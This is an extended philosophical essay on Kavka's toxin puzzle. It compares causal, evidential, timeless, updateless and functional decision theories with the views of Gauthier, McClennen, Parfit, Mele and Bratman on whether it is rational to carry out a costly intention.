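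One of his examples is closer to TDT than his conclusion is. A golfer's follow-through cannot affect the ball, which has already left the club. But a golfer who knows that an injury will prevent her from following through cannot make the right swing. The example also shows that this link fails when the interruption is unforeseen. If somebody seized her club just after impact, the ball would fly just as well, and an unforeseen change of mind at noon would likewise leave the million in the bank.

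Some evidence suggests that people think of the link as loose. *Toxic intentions* reports three experiments on the ordinary concept of intention. The results gave no support to the idea that you cannot voluntarily intend something you have no practical reason to do, and suggested that people see intentions as just as voluntary as decisions. If people are right about this, someone who is going to refuse could still intend to drink, and b could be high. But the experiments concern how people use the concept, and people may be wrong about what they could bring themselves to intend.

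### The record of past winners

In one version of Kavka's story, past winners drank less often than past losers. Suppose that 10 out of 100 winners drank, and 20 out of 100 losers. Then 10 of the 30 drinkers (33%) had won, compared with 90 of the 170 refusers (53%). A follower of EDT who had not seen her balance and knew nothing else relevant would refuse.

Under TDT, the record is evidence about what would happen if your own computation returned "drink". If the scanner works, 90 people in this example sincerely intended to drink and then didn't. If you decide as they did, p may be no higher than q, and under TDT you should refuse too. But the players may have had different ways of deciding. Perhaps the winners followed CDT, talked themselves into the intention overnight, and changed their minds by morning. Their record would then be weak evidence about someone whose intention follows an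 accurate forecast. You would need evidence that you are such a person, and Kavka's story provides none.

The general case for TDT does not strictly cover the toxin puzzle, because Yudkowsky claims an advantage for the theory only on decision-determined problems. In the toxin puzzle, two people who both refuse the toxin can receive different amounts if one of them intended at midnight to drink it. Yudkowsky's rabbi, who changes his mind at the petrol station, would not fool Newcomb's predictor, but he could collect Kavka's million because the scanner detects only whether he had the intention. Kavka's contract also excludes intentions acquired in certain ways, such as through hypnosis, even if you go on to drink.

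The puzzle becomes decision-determined if your intention at midnight always matches your act and you stay within the contract. It then has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with avoiding the illness in place of the $1,000. Without that assumption, TDT can still recommend drinking, but the recommendation depends on an estimate of p and q.

### Kennaway's objection

Kennaway thinks the toxin puzzle is incoherent. In *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, he holds that there is no generally accepted theory that lets you use information about your future decisions in making those same decisions. He argues that the scanner can exist only if your later decision is already determinable at midnight, while the argument against drinking assumes that it is not. He concludes that the thought experiment is inconsistent and therefore proves nothing. He compares the puzzle to the paradox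 that Bertrand Russell found in Gottlob Frege's logic, which mathematicians escaped by restricting which sets they allow. A suitable restriction on decision problems would exclude the scanner but still allow the self-knowledge people actually have.

Kennaway accepts that people can carry out resolutions. He describes a journey on which he had decided to cover 100 miles but grew tired, so he stopped at Alderford to let his tiredness fade enough for him to keep to the decision.

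The objection misdescribes Kavka's argument, which relies on your being able to foresee the afternoon's decision. Kavka denies only that drinking would cause the payment, which is compatible with foreseeing your decision. The scanner doesn't need information about the future either, because it detects a state you are in at midnight. You are free to change your mind in the sense that nothing outside you will stop you. But when Yudkowsky writes that "the future is already written, and we are ourselves the writers," he means that your computation can still have only one output.

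But the reply leaves TDT with two ways to understand the scanner. If it detects only your present state, the story is consistent, and the link between its reading and what you do in the afternoon is as weak or strong as your self-knowledge. If it infallibly predicts whether you will drink, that link is as strong as it could be, but Kennaway's worry returns once you can see the result, because you might be disposed to do the opposite of whatever the machine predicted.

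### Pittard's repeated offer

Pittard's coin-toss variant gives a reason to drink that does not depend on a scanner. A billionaire repeats the offer a large but indefinite number of times, and tails pays only those who would have drunk the toxin on heads. Pittard devised the case to ask whether God could hold to a plan of not preventing evils once doing so would gain nothing further. If the illness counts as a loss of 10,000, being someone who drinks on heads is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 10,000 = 495,000 on each future toss. If your choice now settles what you would do later, these future gains far outweigh the illness from drinking now.

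Pittard tentatively suggests that a rational person's choice helps to cause her later choices. When she decides something on reflection, she endorses acting the same way in every relevantly similar situation, and this endorsement may stay with her. Standard CDT still gives her no reason to drink, because under CDT an act's value depends on the difference it makes. On later tosses she will weigh the benefits and drawbacks that exist then, and drinking today will not alter them. If she is rational, her later choices would therefore be the same whether or not she drinks now.

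Pittard rejects the principle behind this argument using his Button Game. Gavin and Hilda sit in separate rooms, each with a button that gives a mildly painful shock. If at least one of them presses, both win a million. Each is perfectly rational and certain that the other is too. It seems obvious that Gavin should press, but Pittard argues that standard CDT gives no stable verdict. If pressing is rational, Gavin can be certain that Hilda will press, so his own press makes no difference and he has no reason to suffer the shock. If not pressing is rational, Hilda won't press, so Gavin should. Pittard concludes that standard CDT's treatment of the repeated offer is just as unreliable.

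A causal decision theorist could reject the assumption that exactly one choice is rational. If the shock is as bad as losing 10,000, and each player presses with a probability of 99%, neither can do better by changing her own probability, and they miss the million only once in 10,000 games. So the example damages CDT less than Pittard thinks, although it does show that CDT can't justify simply pressing.

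TDT recommends pressing, provided Gavin and Hilda run the same computation. It also handles a version of the repeated offer that defeats Pittard's causal suggestion. Suppose someone erases your memory after every toss and resets your brain to its state before the toss. Your choice now can no longer cause your later choices, and Pittard concedes that a theory based on effects gives you no reason to drink. But you run the same computation after each reset, so its output determines what you would do on every toss.

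Without the resets, the tosses are not exactly alike. At toss 14, you might decide to skip that toxin but drink all the others. Pittard answers that the same reasoning would lead you to skip the toxin at toss 7, so your real policy would be never to drink, and you would never win. A follower of TDT can say the same, but the toss number is an input to her computation, and computations with different inputs are strictly different computations. She has to assume that their outputs are correlated, and Yudkowsky's theory has no complete method for identifying that kind of dependence.

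Pittard accepts that some tosses are different. If you know that one toxin will be red and will make you ill for twice as long as the others, you learn nothing about the others by refusing it, so you would refuse it and could not win on that toss. On a toss you know is the last, you would have nothing more to gain by drinking. You would then know on the toss before it that no money depended on that choice either. The same reasoning would apply to every earlier toss, so the number of tosses has to be indefinite. Kavka's offer comes only once, and Pittard is inclined to agree with him that a rational person could not drink in that case.

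## Whether to drink once the money has arrived

The calculation in favor of drinking assumed that you had not checked your account. Now suppose you have, and the million is there. If you update on this, revising your probabilities to fit what you have learned, you assign the payment a probability of 1 whether or not you drink. Drinking then only lowers your payoff by C. If C is 10,000, you would end up with 990,000 by drinking and 1,000,000 by refusing, so you refuse.

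TDT recommended drinking because the money was more likely to arrive if your output was "drink" than if it was "refuse". A follower of TDT who updates on the money's arrival no longer sees that difference when she has to act. If she foresees this at midnight, she gains no more from the offer than a follower of CDT.

### Choosing a policy from midnight

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Its followers evaluate a choice using the probabilities they had before making an observation. In effect, they compare policies, which are rules that assign an act to each possible observation. In the toxin puzzle, you either find the money or don't, and in each case you can drink or refuse, so there are four policies. Suppose the scanner passes you with probability 0.9 if you would drink on finding the money, and 0.1 if you would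 not.

| Policy | Calculation at midnight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Drink only if paid | 0.9 × (1,000,000 − 10,000) | 891,000 |
| Always drink | 0.9 × 1,000,000 − 10,000 | 890,000 |
| Never drink | 0.1 × 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Drink only if unpaid | 0.1 × 1,000,000 − 0.9 × 10,000 | 91,000 |

The best policy includes drinking if the money has arrived. A follower of UDT therefore drinks after checking her balance, even though she is certain the million is hers. She drinks because her forecast at midnight depended on what she does when she sees the money.

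### Whether "drink only if paid" is the right intention

The table assumes that the scanner treats "drink only if paid" the same as an unconditional intention to drink. But the billionaire is paying for an intention to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon, and "I will drink if I find the money there" may not qualify. Kavka meant the puzzle to concern an unconditional intention, unlike the intention to retaliate if attacked.

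On the other hand, most ordinary intentions have unspoken conditions. Someone who intends to catch the early train does not intend to catch it if the station is on fire. The difference between a conditional and an unconditional intention hardly matters if you are sure the condition will hold. Here, though, the condition is that the money arrives, which depends on whether the scanner counts a conditional resolve to drink as an intention. If it does, you get the money and drink, and otherwise you do neither. Your behavior is consistent with either result, so it cannot show which one was correct.

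A follower of UDT can avoid the problem by resolving to drink whatever the bank reports. This lowers her expected payoff by only 1,000, because she has a 10% chance of being ill without getting the money. The unconditional policy is better if resolving to drink only when the money has arrived lowers her chance of passing the scan from 0.9 to below about 0.899. If the scanner never fails a person who would drink, both policies are worth 990,000. With a fallible scanner, however, the unconditional policy requires her to drink even with an empty account, and she has to be able to foresee at midnight that she would.

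### The hitchhiker in the city

Parfit's hitchhiker is the closest parallel, because the hitchhiker also has to pay for a benefit that she already has. Yudkowsky and Soares count dying in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000. With a driver who detects lies 99% of the time and wants $1,000, the values of the two policies, judged from the desert, are

- pay on arrival: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990
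- refuse on arrival: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

The hitchhiker case differs from the toxin puzzle in two ways. First, the hitchhiker can pay at the city's cash machine only if the driver has taken her there, so the only promise the driver could want is that she will pay if rescued. You can drink the toxin whether or not the money has arrived. Second, a hitchhiker who refuses to pay cheats someone who saved her life, while nobody benefits if you drink the toxin. If paying the driver seems right because of gratitude, the hitchhiker case gives little support to drinking.

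Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these moral overtones do affect people's judgments, because many people who would pay the driver would take both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. In this version both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts the million in the second box only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Suppose you do see both full. Followers of CDT and EDT compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. A follower of FDT, the successor to TDT, takes only the million. If she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, her calculation is

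- leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
- take both on seeing a full box: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for this choice is about the value of information. Economists generally hold that a rational person should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yet a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the second box. Similarly, in the toxin puzzle, if she could keep herself from checking her account, she would drink, and at midnight the offer would be worth 890,000 to her. If she is going to check, she will refuse, and the offer is worth 100,000. She would therefore pay up to 790,000 to stay ignorant. A follower of FDT would pay nothing, because she drinks either way.

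### What the three theories do with the bank statement

In CDT, you hold an observation fixed and work out what your act would cause. FDT's diagram has a separate node for what you would decide on each possible observation, and you use the observation only to choose which node to set. A follower of FDT who finds the million sets the node for "what I decide on seeing the money". The midnight forecast depends on that node, so when she imagines refusing, she imagines a world in which the money probably never came. She reaches the same result as the table above.

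Dai reaches this conclusion by treating the world as a program that calls your decision procedure at various points. When you receive an input, you look for every place where the program calls your procedure with that input, and choose the output that makes the whole run go best. Your procedure's answer to "the money has come" matters both in the afternoon and at midnight, when you forecast that answer.

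Followers of UDT still respond to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best rule gives red a probability equal to the share of the remaining balls that are red, so the AI's predictions change with every draw, just as they would if it updated in the usual way.

Original TDT's recommendation is less clear. Yudkowsky's 2009 formula uses probabilities given the rest of the universe, so a follower of TDT takes account of what she has observed. But the money depends on the output of her computation, and she could use the bank statement in two ways. She could hold it fixed while she supposes each output in turn, and she would then refuse to drink. Or she could use it only to learn about things that do not depend on her output, such as how well the scanner works, and let the money vary with the output. If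 the scanner is reliable, she would then conclude that the money would not have come if her output were "refuse", and she would drink. The second way fits better with Yudkowsky's instruction to follow the arrows out from the output.

Even in this second version, TDT differs from UDT in a case called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he asks you for $100. On tails, he gives you $10,000 if and only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Your computation didn't affect the toss, so a follower of TDT takes heads as settled and keeps her $100. A follower of UDT still counts both outcomes, so she pays. If you start with $100 and the predictor is perfect, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 on average, and being someone who refuses is worth $100.

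Yudkowsky's response to Dai suggests that the original theory updates on such facts. He wrote that it had not occurred to him to apply the same reasoning to all probability updates. He congratulated Dai on perhaps having solved a problem from Yudkowsky's own list of open problems, and thought there might be an argument that forces Dai's conclusion.

A single round of Pittard's coin-toss offer has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with the toxin in place of the $100. When the coin lands heads, a follower of UDT drinks because the policy of drinking was worth 495,000 beforehand. She drinks even on a toss she knows to be the last, where Pittard's own reason to drink no longer applies.

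### The Bomb case

The main objection to all this is that it can require a person to accept a known loss for the sake of something that can no longer happen. William MacAskill (2019) gives an extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict you again.

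MacAskill argues that under FDT you should take Left. Someone who takes Left loses nothing unless the predictor errs. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, their expected loss before the prediction is D dollars divided by a trillion trillion, while someone who takes Right loses $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶.

MacAskill thinks any decision theory should respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what situation they are in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. Taking Left violates this principle, and so does drinking the toxin after the money has arrived. Several commenters on MacAskill's post reply that paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker violates it too, which they count against the principle.

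Drinking after the money has arrived is easier to accept than taking Left in Bomb. A person who takes Left and burns is the victim of an extremely rare error. A person who drinks after finding the million is in the position her policy usually leads to, and she ends up 990,000 better off than if she had never met the billionaire. The toxin puzzle's nearest counterpart to Bomb is drinking with an empty account, which the policy "drink only if paid" never requires. So you could refuse to take Left in Bomb and still drink after the money arrives, but you would need a principle other than Guaranteed Payoffs to separate the two cases, because Guaranteed Payoffs rules out both choices.

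Abram Demski, who defends UDT in the comments, compares MacAskill to a gambler who took an excellent bet, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. Demski thinks a choice should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem, before anyone observes anything. MacAskill had objected that this would commit you to an avocado sandwich if you once expected to prefer avocado, even if you then tasted both and preferred hummus. Demski replies that the best policy is to take whichever you turn out to prefer, so UDT recommends the hummus.

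Demski also holds that every decision problem should come with a definite account of how people come to face it. Bomb has some trouble meeting this requirement because its story opens with the bomb already in view. Kavka's story meets it easily, since it starts with the offer the evening before. But meeting the requirement does not show that the evening's probabilities should govern the afternoon's choice, which is the point in dispute.

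### Disagreement among defenders

Not everyone sympathetic to these theories takes Left. One commenter who finds most of MacAskill's criticisms weak says the answer depends on how the predictor works. If she simulates you reading the note, you are almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. If she does not simulate you and you know she predicted Right, you should take Right. The commenter likens this second case to waking up partway through Parfit's hitchhiker, after the driver has already decided to save you. On this view, the case for drinking the toxin is weaker, because the midnight forecast is not a full simulation of you in the afternoon.

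Another commenter, writing from the standpoint of UDT, thinks the problem lies in what people care about. UDT uses preferences over whole histories of the world, and these do not single out one person in a history as "me". Someone who sees the bomb and cares only about the person now looking at it would take Right, reasoning that Left would burn her if she is real and that she has nothing to lose if she is a simulation. The commenter thinks that human values may well be partly selfish in this way and that UDT cannot accommodate them. Someone objects that such a person would have wanted to commit to Left beforehand, and the commenter answers that she did not do so.

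A MIRI employee who edited Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), a journal article on FDT, defends taking Left but concedes that the case for considering more than the consequences of your act has been less compelling than they would like. Demski calls FDT an umbrella term that its designers left partly vague on purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies, although their paper compares single acts. The choice between these versions matters in some problems with several agents but not in the toxin puzzle, because once the money has arrived, drinking is the better output whatever you would have done without it.

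Another of MacAskill's objections bears on the toxin puzzle more directly than Bomb does. If Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, someone might predict your choice in Newcomb's problem from your nationality. The prediction would not depend on your reasoning, and he argues that FDT would then recommend two-boxing. Demski largely accepts this. In the toxin puzzle, you might forecast at midnight that you will drink because you have kept most of your past resolutions. That forecast could be accurate without depending on the computation you carry out the next afternoon. If you followed FDT, you would then have no reason to drink. You would have one only if you had made the forecast by working through, at least roughly, the decision you would face.

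### What is still on offer in the afternoon

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why he thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is wrong. In his example, you have committed an indiscretion that will ruin you if it becomes public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet if you pay $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, since people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane because you are already being blackmailed, and nothing you choose now can change that.

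Schwarz's objection also applies to the toxin puzzle. By the afternoon you already have the money, so you can only choose whether to be a sick millionaire or a healthy one. Schwarz also doubts that FDT evaluates the act of refusing at all. To assess "refuse after the money has come", a follower of FDT mostly imagines worlds where the money never came and she therefore does not perform that act.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who follow their theory get more of what they want. Schwarz answers that this depends on whom you compare. With the probabilities used earlier, among 1,000 people who would drink after finding the money, 900 get the million and drink, for a net gain of 891 million. Among 1,000 who would not drink, 100 get the million and stay well, for a gain of 100 million. But among only the people who found the money, each one who refuses is 10,000 better off than each one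 who drinks. Both comparisons are correct, but Yudkowsky and Soares use the first to judge the afternoon's choice, while Schwarz thinks only the second concerns the choice a person faces. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

He does give an example meant to show that FDT can do badly even over a whole life. You know that having children would make you miserable, and you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist. You value existing, even miserably, so FDT tells you to have children, and you lead a worse life than a follower of CDT would. FDT goes wrong here because it counts the effects of other people's use of the theory. In the toxin puzzle all the relevant decisions are your own, so this example does not weaken the case for drinking.

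Schwarz would rather change what people care about than how they choose. A follower of CDT with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer, because she prefers ruin to submission. Likewise, one who would mind the shame of abandoning her resolve more than a day's illness would drink the toxin, and could intend to. Kavka had allowed nearly the same exception for people who never release themselves from promises they make to themselves. The exception does not help people who lack such feelings when the billionaire makes his offer.

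### Loyalty to your past self

In a July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied tries to reconcile the two camps by suggesting that FDT and UDT are better understood as theories of commitment than of rational choice. Everyone agrees that binding yourself in advance is sometimes worthwhile. Schmied proposes doing this once, for all cases, by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this "the great commitment" and says that someone who makes it will act just as a follower of FDT would.

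He pictures it as a psychological change, a sense of loyalty to your past self, and compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early and then doing so. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone could stay loyal in Bomb. Drinking the toxin would test that loyalty far less, because it causes only a day's illness.

On this reading, it is good to be bound to drink, even though drinking itself may be irrational. Schmied describes commitment theory as the study of how "we should force our future selves to be irrational". MacAskill had reached a similar position by applying CDT to dispositions as well as acts, so that a rational disposition can produce an irrational act. Schmied offers his proposal as common ground, though he thinks it ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it sets aside. Dai objected to giving up the word "rational", because one aim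 of these theories was an account on which you should always do what is rational.

Yudkowsky objected that a CDT follower who makes a grand commitment does not become an FDT follower, because she has a causal reason to take account of predictions only if they are made after she commits. Schmied thinks the difference hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough beforehand. It also does not matter in the toxin puzzle, provided you commit before midnight.

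The word "rational" does matter there, however, because the billionaire pays for the intention to drink, not for drinking. If you accept that drinking will be irrational and that loyalty gives you no good reason to do it, you fail Kavka's condition for intending to drink, however firmly you have bound yourself. Rudy-Hiller's weaker condition requires only a motive that could explain your drinking, and loyalty to your past self would be one. So you can win the million by making the great commitment if Rudy-Hiller is right about intention, but on Kavka's account you would also have to believe that loyalty is a good reason to drink.

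## Other arguments for carrying out a costly intention

Well before TDT, some philosophers had argued that an earlier intention can give you a good reason to drink. Levy calls their approach the Rationalist Solution and thinks it is arguably the most popular answer to the puzzle among philosophers. They hold that if it is rational tonight to intend an act tomorrow, and tomorrow's circumstances are as you foresaw, it is rational to perform the act, whatever you prefer by then. This reverses the usual order, in which an intention is rational because the act is.

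### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The toxin puzzle is a dynamic choice problem in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). In such a problem, you can do badly over a series of choices even though each one looks right when you make it. Writers on these problems distinguish several kinds of chooser, often using the example of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens and still get home but knows their song will make him want to steer toward them.

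- A naive chooser adopts the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will keep to it. A naive Ulysses sails past unbound, hears the song and changes course.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and plans around it. A sophisticated Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast.
- A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and then carries it out, even if she would choose differently starting afresh. A resolute Ulysses needs no rope.

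A naive chooser would do best in the toxin puzzle, because she would sincerely intend to drink and then change her mind once she was paid. But as Levy reads Kavka, nobody can be naive about this offer, because people can't help thinking tonight about what they will want tomorrow. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she will refuse to drink and looks for a way to bind herself in advance, but Kavka's contract forbids every way of doing so, and she gets nothing. If the illness is as bad as losing $10,000, a resolute chooser, who drinks as she intended, ends up with the equivalent of $990,000.

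Edward McClennen, who defended resolute choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, argues from what it costs to bind yourself. Yudkowsky describes one of McClennen's examples, a game in which Row moves first and Column second. With descriptive names for the moves, the payoffs are these:

| | Column holds back | Column takes advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Row trusts Column | Row 4, Column 3 | Row 1, Column 4 |
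| Row plays safe | Row 3, Column 1 | Row 2, Column 2 |

Column does better by taking advantage, whatever Row has done. Row can work this out, so she plays safe and they get 2 each, although both would prefer the outcome in which she trusts him and he holds back, which gives her 4 and him 3. Column could pay for a device that forces him to hold back, which might leave him with 2.8 after the expense. If he could instead resolve to hold back, and Row could tell that he had, he would keep the full 3.

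Applied to the toxin, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. You win the million only if you intend at midnight to drink.
2. A sophisticated chooser can form that intention only by binding herself, which is costly where it is possible at all.
3. A resolute chooser can form it without binding herself.
4. If one way of choosing serves your aims better than another, it is the more rational way to choose.
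5. So it is rational to be resolute, and therefore to drink.

A critic can accept the first four steps and still reject the last, because a way of choosing might be worth having even if it sometimes produces an irrational act. The Ulysses example doesn't settle the matter either. As Yudkowsky points out on behalf of causal decision theorists, Ulysses ties himself up because his preferences will change, while Column wants the same things throughout and binds himself to influence Row. The toxin puzzle resembles Column's problem, with the scanner in Row's place. Both at midnight and in the afternoon, you would rather be a healthy millionaire than a sick one. So you could think Ulysses should hold his course and still see no reason to drink.

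### Gauthier's argument from the whole plan

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, starts with an example of two farmers. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbor's a week later, and you would both gain by harvesting together. But you are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped you, you will have nothing to gain by helping her. She will help only if you sincerely assure her that you will return the favor, and she is a good judge of sincerity. If you choose each act by its consequences from that moment on, you can't give her this assurance, and you both harvest alone.

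Gauthier concludes that you have misunderstood your reasons. His argument for drinking the toxin has the same structure:

1. You would be better off intending to drink and then drinking than never having the intention.
2. If you take yourself to be rational, you can form the intention only if you believe that drinking will not be irrational.
3. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go best, counting the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it recommends.
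4. Deliberating in a way that holds you to beneficial intentions makes it possible to win the million, and judging each act separately does not.
5. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating recommends it.
6. So it is rational to drink, and you can intend to.

The first premise compares 990,000 with 0. It leaves out the 1,000,000 you would get if you intended to drink, collected the money and then refused. Gauthier agrees with Kavka that nobody can plan this, though it can happen.

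Gauthier also tries to make drinking seem less strange. He imagines that you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer that releases the toxin in the morning. If this would convince the billionaire that you intended to drink, you would surely accept a wretched night as well as a day's illness. Deciding to drink would get you the same million and a better night. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". But a person tied to the couch cannot choose in the morning whether to drink, so the example shows only that the intention is worth a bad night and a day's illness, which Kavka never denied.

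Gauthier thinks that even when an intention was worth forming, you should carry it out only if you expect to end up better off than if you had never committed yourself. He had earlier defended a stronger view, that a commitment that was rational given what you knew at the time stays binding however things turn out. He gave it up because of threats. If you threaten to retaliate and the other person ignores you, retaliating leaves you worse off than if you had made no threat. In the extreme case, which he calls an apocalyptic threat, retaliating would ruin you.

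Gauthier's revised test distinguishes the toxin puzzle from Bomb, which MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs could not do. If you drink after the money has arrived, you are 990,000 better off than if you had never formed the intention. If you had committed to taking Left and then found the bomb there, you would burn to death, whereas without the commitment you would have lost $100. By this test, you should therefore drink the toxin but not take Left. You should also not drink if the money hasn't arrived, because you would be ill and gain nothing.

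Gauthier illustrates a drawback of the revision with a harvest that depends on luck. Helping each other is worth 8 to you with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 6.4, compared with 5 if you harvest without your neighbor's help. Your neighbor expects 10 from helping you if you will return her help regardless, 8 if you will return it only when you are lucky, and 9 from not helping you. Only an unconditional assurance would persuade her to help, but you can't sincerely give one because you know you would break it if you were unlucky.

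A fallible scanner creates the same difficulty, because if you wouldn't drink the toxin after finding your account empty, your intention to drink is only conditional. Gauthier's remedy is to adopt policies that cover many occasions. If you expected many such offers, you could drink even when unpaid, as long as the whole policy left you better off than having none. This doesn't help with a single offer.

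### Whether a good plan makes each part of it rational

Levy accepts that intending to drink and then drinking is the better plan but denies that drinking is therefore rational. Gauthier judges the plan by comparing its outcome with the outcome of the alternative plan. Levy argues that we should judge drinking the same way, by comparing its outcome with the outcome of refusing. Refusing is better by 10,000, so on his view a rational plan can include an irrational act.

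*Assure and Threaten* contains an explicit argument for treating acts differently from plans, though Levy says that Gauthier offers none. Truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how anyone reasons, so a false belief stays false however useful it is. Gauthier denies that single acts have a comparable standard. In his view, whether an act is rational depends on the way of deliberating that recommends it, and whether that way of deliberating is rational depends on how well your life goes if you use it. If he is right, the parity fails. Levy gives little independent support for his assumption that an act's outcome is enough to settle whether it is rational.

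Gauthier's main argument for his account is that the standard view makes rationality self-defeating, since a rational person would have to get around her own rationality to get the million. He concedes at the end of the article that, on his own account, a rational person still can't make an apocalyptic threat, even when making one would save her from disaster. His account therefore only makes rationality self-defeating less often than the standard view does, which is a weaker reason to prefer it.

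Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, distinguishes an intention from the act that follows from it. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe, and you take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on you. The robber sees you take it and knows what it does. While insane, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts gains you nothing. Parfit thinks the burning is an unwelcome side effect of a useful state of mind, and that it would be very hard to believe it was rational. On this view, drinking the toxin is also an unwelcome side effect, in this case of an intention that has already won you the money.

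The robber example is a weaker objection to *Assure and Threaten* than to the earlier work Parfit was answering, in which an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. *Assure and Threaten* is about carrying out plans, and someone who burns their manuscripts in a fit of madness isn't doing that. Another of Parfit's examples is harder to answer. You live on a desert island and have trained yourself to ignore threats, which once saved your life. Now someone threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. You are still better off over your whole life than if you had never acquired the disposition, so a test like Gauthier's tells you to keep the coconut and die. Parfit asks why you should remain faithful to a disposition merely because it helped you once. You could ask the same about drinking the toxin when the million is in your account and only the illness lies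 ahead. Parfit does allow that Gauthier's view has some appeal when applied to promises.

Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes how both Gauthier and McClennen connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it. Mele's earlier paper, *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (1992), gives grounds for doubting Gauthier's second premise. In it, Ted, the man cursed to drink toxins, has a brother, Fred, who slips the toxin into his own tea, intending to drink it the next day after he has forgotten it is there. Fred breaks the billionaire's rule against forgetting, but like Ted he intends to do something he has no reason to do.

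If these intentions are possible, you can intend to drink without believing that drinking is rational. Gauthier could reply that Ted and Fred have unusual grounds for expecting to drink. An ordinary person who thinks drinking would be irrational will expect to refuse, and Mele agrees that this expectation probably stops most of us from intending to drink.

In Mele's version, the billionaire pays only people who are also convinced at midnight that they will have no reason to drink. This disqualifies anyone who accepts Gauthier's argument, and any follower of TDT who expects to drink, because they believe they will have a reason. Ted could still qualify. Kavka's contract has no such condition, so Gauthier's argument and TDT can answer Kavka's puzzle without answering Mele's.

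### A promise to yourself

Another argument treats the resolution as a promise:

1. When you formed the intention to drink, you promised yourself that you would.
2. A promise obliges you to keep it, and this one has made you a million dollars richer.
3. The obligation outweighs a day's illness.
4. So you have sufficient reason to drink.

Levy replies that the obligation can't be moral, because you made the promise to get rich and breaking it harms nobody else. He also finds it close to nonsense that you could owe a moral duty to your past self, especially once the motive for the promise has been satisfied. At most you have a practical obligation to look after your overall interests, and in the afternoon refusing to drink serves those interests better.

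Gauthier does not support this argument. In a 1997 article that Levy quotes, he denies that a rational person treats her past self like another person, and says she has no reason to give weight to concerns she has since dropped. His own argument relies on the benefits of the plan, not on a debt to the past self who made it.

A defender of drinking can instead appeal to its later effects. If you break this resolution, you may trust your resolutions less, and you might need that trust to keep to a diet or to win some later offer. If losing it would be worse for you than the illness, drinking is the better act even under CDT. But this reason disappears if you don't expect to need your resolve again, and a single lapse in such an unusual case might do little harm to your self-trust.

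### When to abandon an intention

Michael Bratman gives resolutions some authority without treating them as promises. People have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do from one day to the next, so they benefit from not readily reconsidering their intentions. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman 2005) applies this to a person who likes wine at dinner but wants to work afterward. She adopts a policy of drinking one glass, but at dinner she briefly values a second glass more than refraining.

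Bratman holds that the earlier policy is the default and that the burden of proof is on changing it. Normally, though, a clear present preference for something else overrides the default, and he calls following the policy regardless "policy worship." The drinker's one-glass policy still holds because she knows she would later regret having a second glass and would be glad to have refused it.

Bratman addressed Kavka's case in a 1998 chapter, *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*. Holton's lecture notes, *Strength of Will* (2009), describe Bratman's "no regret condition", under which it is rational to stick with a resolution if, at the end of the plan, you would be glad to have stuck with it and would regret having abandoned it. Drinking the toxin appears to meet neither requirement. Once you have the million, drinking brings you a day's illness and nothing to be glad of, and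 if you refuse, you are rich and well with nothing to regret. Bratman also accepts that you shouldn't form an intention if you believe it will be rational to abandon it when the time comes, which would rule out forming the intention to drink. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle, and Levy reads Bratman as sympathetic to Kavka's argument.

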